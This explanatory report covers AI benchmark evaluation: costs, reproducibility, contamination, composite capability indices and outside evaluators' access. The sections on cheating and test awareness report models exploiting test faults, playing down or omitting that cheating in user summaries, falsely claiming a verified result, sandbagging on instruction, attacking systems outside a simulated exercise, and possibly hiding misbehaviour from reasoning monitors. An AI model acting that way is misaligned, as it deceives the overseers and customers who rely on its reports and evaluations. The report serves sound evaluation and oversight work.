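Opus 4.1 with CORE-Agent cost six times as much as Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Code and solved fewer tasks, so a buyer would have no reason to choose it for this work. An agent is on the cost-performance frontier if no other agent is at least as good for less money. Four of the seven agents are on it: the two cheapest and the Claude 4.5 models with Claude Code. The best choice among those four depends on how much a failure costs the buyer.

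The agent with the lowest cost per solved task also fails most often. A company that pays someone to find and redo the failures might well save money with Opus 4.5. The leaderboard's cost figures don't account for discounts on text that a model reads repeatedly, so a real bill could be lower.

Other benchmarks show even larger differences in cost. Princeton University's *HAL* lists two agents that both scored 9.2% on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. The agent using OpenAI's o3 cost $111, and the one using o4-mini cost $1.74. On Online Mind2Web, a GPT-5 agent scored 42.3% for $171 and a Claude Sonnet 4 agent scored 40.0% for $1,577.

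Prices change quickly, so a table of costs goes out of date even faster than a table of scores. The price of o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release. HAL also records how many tokens each agent used, so readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. Kan and colleagues report that, as of late 2026, OpenAI's models make up almost the whole frontier on GDPx, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash just included at the cheap end.

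### Why outsiders often can't repeat a test

Sometimes the tested model no longer exists or never went on sale. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was not the version that scored 87.5% on the ARC puzzles, so no customer could check that score. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace a model with another under the same name without notice, or serve a compressed version. A second run can then give a different score even if both testers did everything correctly.

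Safeguards cause a similar problem. Google's Gemini 4 Neon leads GDPx in biology, but Kan and colleagues think this is probably because the OpenAI and Anthropic models refuse more of the tasks. Outsiders who test the public versions measure refusals along with ability.

Tasks can also stop working. The HAL team removed one CORE-Bench task because the original paper relied on a dataset whose web address no longer works. Tests on live websites get harder when the sites add checks to block bots.

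Keeping test questions private protects the answers, but then only the organisation that holds the questions can repeat the test, and everyone else has to take its word for the result. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies give their internal tests to outside bodies, which would run them on many companies' models and publish the results while keeping the questions secret. It suggests that, until such bodies exist, the companies agree on common methods for running public tests.

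Many runs are too expensive to repeat. Kapoor and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected the run to cost about $20,000, half as much as all their other runs combined. HAL has since stopped adding new models while the team works on reliability, so its leaderboard can't be used to check developers' claims from late 2026.

Finally, outsiders can't match a harness they know nothing about. The HAL team says that most results are published without naming the harness, although the team's own experience with Opus 4.5 shows that the choice can nearly double a score. This is the easiest of these obstacles to remove, because a developer that has run a test already knows which harness it used.

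## Scores raised by leaked answers, cheating or awareness of the test

Rerunning a test doesn't correct a score that is too high because the model has already seen the answers. Cheating and test awareness can also persist across reruns, and people often confuse the three problems. Suppose a model has to repair a program. If it remembers the published repair from its training, that is contamination. If it gets the task marked as solved without repairing the program, that is cheating. If it works out that it is being tested and behaves differently from how it would for a customer, that is test awareness.

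Contamination and undetected cheating raise a model's score. Awareness of being tested can raise or lower it, and a model that deliberately underperforms looks less capable than it is.

### Leaked answers

Developers train models on huge amounts of internet text, which contains the questions and answers of many benchmarks. They try to filter these out, usually by searching for passages that match a test question word for word, but such filters miss reworded questions.

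Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of Olmo 3 for tasks that matched a test question in substance but not in wording. They found at least one match for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a test drawn from the contest site CodeForces. The MBPP figure is unsurprising, since any large collection of code will include exercises as basic as flattening a nested list. None of the filters they tried, including reconstructions of those used for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, removed more than 6.5% of the matches.

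To measure the effect on scores, they took 250 problems from MuSR, a reasoning test, and wrote four altered versions of each problem in one half of the set. They trained three small models on 10,000 examples, including these 500, and trained copies of the models on clean examples only. The contaminated models scored 13 to 17 points higher than the clean ones on the 125 problems whose altered versions were in their training data. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125, although no versions of those were in the training data.

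Olmo 3 did not improve on a similar test from another source, which suggests that it had learned the pattern of MuSR problems rather than how to reason better. This evidence is weak, because the model did little better than guessing on the other test.

The amount of contamination was meant to be realistic. Versions of each problem made up 4 in every 10,000 training examples, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues had estimated for MBPP. But MBPP exercises are unusually common, and the altered problems together made up 5% of the training examples. The models were also far smaller than frontier models. The experiment shows that contamination can add ten points to a score, but it can't be used to work out how many points to subtract from GPT-6 Astra's score.

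### Private, new and reworded questions

The simplest defence is to keep the questions private. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a biology test for which OpenAI had scientists write up 52 laboratory procedures they had used themselves, with three questions on each. Anyone who had adapted a published procedure had to change several of its steps. But to test a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to train on them.

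Comparing scores on public and private questions, as Humanity's Last Exam is designed to allow, can also miss contamination. In the MuSR experiment, contamination inflated scores on the "public" half by 13 to 17 points. The contaminated models gained almost as much on the problems they had not seen, so the gap between the two halves would have been only about three to six points.

Questions written after a model's training cannot have been in its training data. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates such questions and a way to check for memorisation. The tester removes one of the wrong options from a multiple-choice question and asks the model to restore it. A capable model can work out the right answer, but it is very unlikely to guess the exact wording of a wrong one unless it has seen the question.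 In the paper's tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 restored far fewer options in the new questions than in existing benchmarks. New questions can still end up in later models' training data once they are published.

Testers can also reword old questions, which should leave their difficulty about the same. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) did this with 100 questions from MMLU, the broad exam. Six models scored an average of 7.0 points lower, and almost 20 points lower in law and ethics. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports drops of 13.3 and 15.8 points after changes to 89 coding tasks.

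*Reveree* (2026) tested agents on puzzles that require working out how a program functions without its source code. Renaming or paraphrasing the puzzles lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 7.7 points and GPT-5's by up to 30. But each model was tested only on puzzles it had solved before, so its score could not rise, and it might have failed some on a second attempt even with the original wording.

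A drop in score when questions are reworded does not prove contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models also often answer a reworded question correctly after failing the original. Some of the changes therefore come from sensitivity to wording, so a fair comparison has to count gains as well as losses.

A model that has learned a leaked answer can still use it when the question is reworded, so a steady score across rewordings doesn't prove that a test is clean. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created programming tasks with four possible answers, where the right one depended on a private fact that no model could work out. Models that had not seen the fact scored about 25%, as they would by guessing. Training on the facts raised scores by 3.2 to 10.7 points. Paraphrasing the tasks barely changed the gain, and restructuring them still left a gain of 2.8 to 5.6 points.

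The most direct evidence of leaked answers is a model reproducing something it should not know. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that agents working on Terminal-Bench 4.0 stated grading rules that were not in their instructions, and that some models reproduced entire benchmark questions with their answers. The paper took its method for finding hidden rules from a report by Schaeffer and Räuker, who had concluded that Kimi K3.1 Pro recalls such rules. Kimi leads GPT-6.2 Astra by only two tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a gap that a little leaked information could account for.

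### The model that METR could not measure

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and reported the results on 26 June. METR ran its usual software tasks with access to the model's private reasoning, and found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about the expected answers or the hidden checks on its work.

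METR then estimated Sol's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that Sol should complete half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
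| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None published |

An invented example shows why the estimates are so far apart. Suppose a model attempts a 16-hour task ten times. It cheats in four runs, and in the other six it succeeds three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops the runs with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the model's success rate falls about as slowly with task length as Claude Opus 4.6's does, those rates imply horizons of about 4, 16 and 66 hours.

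METR normally counts cheating as failure, which is reasonable because the model did not do the work. But if the model could have solved the task honestly, the estimate of the model's ability is too low. The estimate could instead be too high if reviewers missed some of the cheating, since those runs would count as successes.

There is also a good argument for leaving out the cheating runs, because they don't show whether the model could have solved the task. Excluding them works well if the model cheats on a random selection of tasks, but in Sol's case it left no data for several of the long tasks most useful to METR for measuring a strong model. The resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

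Success by cheating is weak evidence that a model can handle long tasks, because a shortcut can be as easy in a task that would take a person a week as in one that would take an hour. METR also trusts this set of tasks only up to about 16 hours, far below an estimate of 270 hours. The arguments for counting cheating as success are that the model's result passed the grader and that finding a fault in a test can take skill. It may also seem unfair to penalise a model for taking a shortcut that the instructions did not clearly forbid.

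METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. This judgment is plausible, but much weaker than a measurement. The benchmark results came from OpenAI, which also had the right to review METR's text, and the trend is one of the things METR's tests are supposed to check.

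The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both.

### Catching and preventing cheating

Evaluators look for cheating by reading the record of each run, often with another model's help. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that detected many cases. A model's own account of its work is less reliable. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Sol machine-learning tasks with impossibly high targets. Sol often played down its cheating in its summaries for the user, or left it out, even though it had called the strategy cheating in its private reasoning.

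The main remedies are to fix the faults that make cheating possible and to state the rules clearly. METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, and a later AISI experiment supports this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated security exercises in which Astra could attack systems outside the exercise. Astra attacked them in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled it out more explicitly.

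How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test, so Sol's record with METR does not mean that it cheats more than other models on every test. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of runs, compared with 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

### When a model recognises a test

Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they seem to be in a test, and evaluators count how often this happens. OpenAI's two system cards include the following results, some from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

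| Test | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo, GPT-5.6 release | GPT-5.5: 43% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 16% |
| Apollo, GPT-6 Astra release | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | GPT-6 Astra: 41.1% |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | GPT-6 Astra: 9.6% |

GPT-5.5's two figures are quite different, so only figures within a row are comparable. The amount of reasoning also affects the figures. At its highest effort setting, Astra mentioned being in a test in 50.6% of Apollo's runs. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence about how it would behave elsewhere.

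These figures also miss cases where a model recognises a test without writing that down. Sol's 16% could mean that it noticed fewer tests than GPT-5.5 or that it mentioned them less often. Anthropic examined Claude Sonnet 5's internal states and found that they largely distinguished tests from real use. The effect on the model's behaviour has been modest so far.

Researchers can also measure how well models tell tests from real use, but the results depend on the method. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that models' rankings could change depending on which model had produced the examples of real use. A prompt that brought out one model's ability to spot tests could leave another scoring close to chance.

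OpenAI says that evaluators can treat a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how they will grade it. It is hard to predict whether this raises or lowers the score, because models often guess wrong. In one of Apollo's assessments, Sol was completely mistaken about the purpose of the test in about 70% of runs.

### Scores that are too low

A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this to avoid the safeguards that developers add when a model scores high on tests of dangerous knowledge. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on one such test, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. If a company required extra safeguards for any model scoring above 80%, that drop would be enough to avoid them.

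That experiment shows that the models can underperform when told to, not that they do so unprompted. When Apollo gave Sol a reason to answer incorrectly, its accuracy did not drop. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Claude Mythos 5.1. These findings are somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably tell if Astra underperformed covertly.

Refusals can also lower a score, without any attempt to mislead the tester. On a set of 60 unpublished biology questions, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. Its true score is probably between the two, because it might have got some of the refused questions wrong.

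The best remedy for test awareness is to make tests resemble ordinary work. OpenAI takes real coding sessions by its employees and has the new model continue them with simulated tools. When a second model was asked to pick the real session from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra recognised the simulated sessions as tests more often than this suggests, mentioning that it was in a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% for the various models in the original sessions.

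Sandbagging is less of a concern for the scores in a launch announcement than for tests of dangerous abilities. A model that held back on the launch tests would only make its developer's product look worse, but one that hid a dangerous ability could leave the public with too little protection.

### What to infer from cheating

Some people see cheating as a sign of capability, because a model needs skill to find a fault that the test's designers missed. Finding such faults is much of the job in cybersecurity. If they are right, an evaluator can conclude that Sol is good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, but not that it could do a 270-hour programming job, because it never did the work such a job involves.

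Others attribute the cheating to the test itself. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Google's Gemini sometimes breaks rules because it mistakes a test for a puzzle that calls for unconventional methods, or for a simulation without consequences. If a model has misread the task, its cheating is weak evidence of how it would treat a customer, and the evaluator should fix the task and run it again. AISI's experiment with clearer instructions supports this view, but misunderstanding can't explain every case, since Sol described some of its own strategies as cheating.

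Another possibility is that the model's aims are at fault, and that it puts finishing a task or passing a check ahead of what the user wants. OpenAI attributes Sol's behaviour partly to training that made it more persistent. It also saw similar behaviour when its staff used Sol for everyday work, where there was no test to misread. In one case, Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation when it knew it had not. If this explanation is right, evaluators can expect the model to sometimes take similar shortcuts for customers, who should therefore check its work. The explanation does not help evaluators estimate the model's time horizon.

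More than one explanation can apply to Sol. The evidence from real work makes it likely that Sol's aims are faulty, and flaws in the tests gave it opportunities to act on those aims.

METR found it partly reassuring that Sol cheated openly, because OpenAI had detected and reported the cheating and so would probably have noticed worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

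GPT-6 Astra may be such a model. OpenAI found it better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope, but Astra's written reasoning also reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. The improvement is probably partly real, because in simulated coding work Astra had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol even when neither model mentioned being in a test. Astra could still have recognised some of those tests without mentioning it.

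## Indices that combine many benchmarks

An index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, so leaked answers or a faulty grader in any one test distort the result less. An index can also keep tracking progress after individual benchmarks become saturated, which happens to most within one to three years, according to Epoch AI.

### Joining old tests to new ones

Models from different years have often not taken the same tests. The table below gives some of the results that Epoch AI used for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), along with each model's index score as of autumn 2025. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice papers for a mathematics competition. The FrontierMath scores are for the three easier tiers.

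| Model | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B (July 2023) | 17% | – | – | 98 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 92% | 1% | – | 126 |
| o1-mini, high effort (September 2024) | – | 47% | 1% | 137 |
| GPT-5, medium effort (August 2025) | – | 87% | 25% | 150 |

Llama 2-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, but they can still be compared indirectly. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS, so OTIS must be much harder. GPT-5 scored 87% on OTIS and 25% on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath is harder still. Every model scored on two tests helps show how much harder one is than the other, and a chain of these comparisons connects the weakest model with the strongest. Epoch AI now links 41 benchmarks this way.

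### The formula

Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on three numbers:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *α* is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

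Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, but one has a difficulty of 140 and the other 160. A developer replaces a model whose ECI is 164 with one whose ECI is 174.

| Model's capability | Easier benchmark (D = 140) | Harder benchmark (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 164 | 92% | 60% |
| 174 | 97% | 80% |

The same improvement adds 20 points on the harder benchmark and only five on the easier one, but it multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on both. The odds rise from 1.5:1 to about 4:1 on the harder benchmark, and from 11:1 to about 30:1 on the easier one.

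The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI gives the example of two tests with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. WeirdML will therefore stay useful for longer, but it is worse at separating two models of nearly equal ability.

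METR's time-horizon curve has the same mathematical form as the model behind Epoch AI's ECI, with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of human working time as difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people, while Epoch AI infers it from models' scores. The ECI therefore needs no human timings, but its points don't correspond to a familiar unit such as hours.

Epoch AI's software estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. It doesn't use a model's size, developer or release date. Many sets of values fit equally well, because the predictions stay the same if you add 50 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. To fix the scale, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the autumn 2025 data, GPT-5 at medium effort is the version set at 150.

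A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are less informative. For example, if luck typically moves a score of 50% by five percentage points on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, this creates an uncertainty of about two ECI points. Near 97%, luck moves the score by less than two percentage points under the formula, but capability barely affects the score either, so the uncertainty is nearly six ECI points.

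Errors in an answer key also distort capability estimates more when a model scores near the top of a benchmark. The invented model with a capability of 174 should score 97% on the easier benchmark. If 6% of the key is wrong and the model loses those marks, it scores 91%, which corresponds to a capability of only 163. Its scores on other benchmarks would offset much of this error, unless most of those benchmarks are also nearly saturated.

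### What the scores mean

In September 2026, Lee put GPT-6 Astra first on the ECI with 166, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 and listed Astra at 169. Later that month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put Fable 5.2 and the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of the index, and Epoch AI rated the two about equal.

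Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that all the scores are fitted together, so new models and new results can shift a model's score even if its own results are unchanged. GPT-6 Astra's rise from 166 to 169 could have come from such a shift or from new results for Astra itself, so it does not mean that the model improved. Older models' scores have moved by similar amounts. For example, o3 scored about 144 in the autumn 2025 data and 147 in Epoch AI's later trend data.

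Scores should therefore be compared only when they come from the same fit. Fable 5.2 leads Astra by five points when both scores come from the November fit, but by eight when Astra's score comes from the September fit. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 where Astra would score 50%, a five-point lead gives Fable 5.2 an expected score of 62%.

Small leads may be due to chance. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3 spans 3.2 points, from 145.3 to 148.5, so Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 in September was not decisive. Scores also depend on how much a model reasons. In the autumn 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 with a 32,000-token reasoning budget and 138.1 without one.

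The ECI's zero point is arbitrary, so a model that scores 174 is not 16% more capable than one that scores 150. Epoch AI intends a ten-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but warns that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. For a law firm, ten points might make a model slightly more useful, or might make an unreliable assistant reliable enough to work alone.

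Epoch AI found that the best index score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. A year at that rate would raise the best model's score from 50% to 80% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. At the same rate, the best index score would rise from o1-mini's 136.6 in September 2024 to about 167 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 is seven points above that, but some of the gap may come from the same refitting that could have raised Astra's score.

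### Averages and private indices

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test scores. It is easier to understand than the ECI, but equal steps in capability raise an average less and less as scores approach the maximum. With the two invented benchmarks, a model at 164 would average 76%, one at 174 would average 88%, and one at 184 would average 95%.

Artificial Analysis deals with this by replacing tests and changing their weights, which changes every model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in OpenAI's launch table in September and 53 on the Artificial Analysis site later that month. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now gives it 57. These scores come from different versions of the index, so charting them together would show a misleading fall and partial recovery. The average works for ranking current models under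 one version. The ECI is better for trends, because an old model can keep its place after its tests have become too easy for frontier models.

METR has its own index, the MCI, and Kinniment and colleagues describe how they model it in an appendix to their November 2026 update. METR has good reason to want a second measure because the strongest models had become too capable for its earlier time-horizon tasks.

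Anthropic applies Epoch AI's method to both public and internal benchmarks. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, this version, usually called the AECI, first appeared in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published the results there only as a plot, so the article uses values read off the plot. Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes its code and data. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the method, and some of its staff helped write it, but outsiders can use the code to check whether this has favoured Google's models.

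An internal index lets Anthropic include tests that nobody outside has seen and score models it has not released. But outsiders can't tell whether the company trained its models for those tests or chose tests on which they were improving quickly.

The choice of tests alone may explain why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's show different trends. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests, as a best guess, that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch AI's scale. If so, a company that improved faster at coding than at mathematics would seem to speed up more on Anthropic's index than on Epoch AI's, even if both indices were right.

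Selective reporting can also bias public indices. Some of the scores in the ECI come from developers, who may report only flattering ones. Epoch AI reduces this bias by running tests itself and by using independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. It can't fully correct for developers who train their models to score highly on well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more, so the index may understate how far behind those models are.

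### One number for many skills

The most common objection to an index is that it hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra led the ECI in September, but in Epoch AI's separate scores for each field, it had a record 170 in mathematics and trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. The overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model to write software.

These separate scores use the same scale as the general index. Astra's 170 means that it did as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Epoch AI calculates a score for a field only if the model has scored between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field. Two benchmarks are limited evidence of ability across a whole field, so a three-point difference in one of these scores deserves even more caution than the same difference in the general index.

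A single component of an index can also obscure differences. GPT-6 Astra made a large gain on AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) attributes the gain mainly to a fall in the model's hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, meaning that Astra was much more likely to admit when it did not know an answer. Its accuracy rose only modestly. On a test of long office jobs, Astra's analysis was better than its predecessor's, but its presentation was worse.

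A single number describes most models fairly well, because a model that is good at one kind of test is usually good at the others. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for patterns in benchmark scores that general capability did not explain and found a second dimension. Claude models were at one end, relatively strong at agentic tasks and relatively weak at mathematics and vision, so Burnham called it "Claudiness". The mix of tests in an index therefore affects trends as well as rankings. If developers shift their efforts from mathematics to agentic work, an index made up mostly of mathematics tests will show a slowdown even if overall progress is steady.

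### The speed-up of 2024

Measuring a change in the rate of progress is harder than ranking models, because small errors in the scores can produce large errors in the slope. The strongest evidence of an acceleration is for 2024. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before, and the best-fitting date for the change was April 2024. METR's time horizon showed a smaller acceleration of 40%, and its best-fitting date was October 2024.

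Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. The April date is about five months too early for that explanation, since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September. But only a few models set records each year, which is too few to date a break to the month.

In another analysis, Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests.

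The agreement among the three measures is limited evidence of a general speed-up, because all three rely on the easily checked tasks that suit reinforcement learning best. Scores on all three could rise faster while progress on messier work continued at the same pace. Researchers also design new benchmarks around what the latest models can almost do, and developers then work to improve their scores, so a pattern in an index can partly reflect when people wrote the tests.

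### Did Anthropic speed up again in 2025?

On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the best data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

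Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks, a qualification that readers of news reports can easily miss. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes Anthropic as developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

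The size of the acceleration depends on which models the analyst includes and the trend shape they assume. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph of the index with different trend lines. The table compares some of the results.

| Analysis | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
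| dprkay, with a sudden jump at Claude Mythos Preview and a new slope after it | 1.63 times |
| dprkay, with a jump and a new slope that starts ten weeks later | 1.69 times |

The last two figures are not directly comparable with METR's, because dprkay measures the speed-up against the trend before Mythos Preview, while METR uses the trend before October 2025.

At the low end of METR's range, there is hardly any acceleration. The estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and METR gives two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

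A jump is plausible because Mythos Preview was a larger and more powerful kind of model than the Claude Opus models before it. Anthropic calculated that it scored 5.8 points above the earlier trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above that trend. If the new model size fully explained the jump, Anthropic would have made a single large gain and then returned to its old pace.

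A one-off jump in an index and a lasting increase in its pace lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year and rose by 29 in the latest year. The forecast for the next year is another 29 points if the pace has nearly doubled, but only 15 if 14 of the latest points were a one-off jump.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), accepts that the data on public models alone could fit a single jump with no change of pace afterwards. He argues that the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, because their results continue to rise faster than the old trend. Including them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is a good argument against a jump alone, but it depends on a few models that outsiders can't test.

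It does not rule out a jump combined with a smaller change of pace, which dprkay expected to find. After trying several versions, dprkay tentatively concluded that METR is right about the current pace, but that the speed-up was closer to 1.5 for much of 2026. dprkay also warned that the error bars are so large that the apparent pattern could be noise. Together, these fits make some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but they don't establish that its pace has doubled.

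### What an index can't show about the cause

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, because Anthropic's staff use Claude in their research. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, when the new trend began. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the central finding significant despite its limitations.

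The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. He thinks the 2024 speed-up in the ECI mainly reflected faster progress at OpenAI, whose models then held most of the records. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Each company's rate of improvement roughly doubled once, at different times, so Anthropic may have been late to benefit from large-scale training of reasoning models. Few people attributed OpenAI's 2024 speed-up to help from AI agents, because agents were not good enough then.

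This explanation fits the public scores well and accounts for why the industry's best score did not speed up twice. But Anthropic was already selling a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the explanation only works if Anthropic expanded its reasoning training much later than it started. METR saw internal data that could bear on this, but outsiders can't check it.

If the cause was a single change in training methods, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along a new straight line, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, the line should keep getting steeper. Telling the two apart may take several more models, and METR says the benchmarks in Anthropic's index are increasingly saturated.

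## Outside evaluators: access, independence and the law

METR based its estimate of Anthropic's pace on internal data that the public will probably never see. Readers who don't want to take a developer's word can rely on METR instead, but they need reasons to trust METR. The value of a third-party evaluator's findings depends on what it could examine and how much control the developer had over what the evaluator published.

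### Four degrees of access

| What the evaluator gets | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether customers get the advertised performance | What the model can do without its safeguards, or what unreleased models can do |
| The model before release | Whether there is a problem, while the developer can still act on it | Whether the released version will behave the same way |
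| The model's private reasoning and the developer's answers to questions | Whether the model wrote about cheating or being tested, and what the developer reports from its own tests | Whether the developer's answers are true and complete |
| The developer's records, staff and internal tools | Whether public statements match the internal evidence | Anything the developer withholds |

An evaluator that tests only the public product has the least access, but it can publish without the developer's approval. Artificial Analysis, for example, could report that GPT-6.2 Astra was no better at coding on its index, whether or not OpenAI agreed. An evaluator with deeper access usually learns things it has promised to keep confidential, which gives the developer some control over what the evaluator publishes.

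Deeper access also doesn't always include the shallower kinds. An evaluator can spend weeks reading a company's records without ever running its newest model.

### METR's tests before release

METR's evaluations in 2026 range from a quick test to almost three months of work with a company's internal data. In the quick test, of Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities with its 38 hard tasks. METR said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from the developer. When an evaluator's tasks are too easy to find the limit of a model's abilities, the evaluator has to rely more on the developer's own evidence.

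OpenAI gave METR more access and information for GPT-5.6 Sol, also in June. METR received the final model, a second version without the usual guardrails, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and answers to a questionnaire. The second version reduces the risk that refusals will be mistaken for inability, and the guide reduces the risk that a badly configured harness will lower the score. The raw reasoning helps reviewers find cheating, which mattered a great deal for Sol because METR's three estimates of its time horizon differed only in how they treated cheating.

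In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. METR says the two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. This is believable, since METR wrote frankly about how often Sol cheated. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

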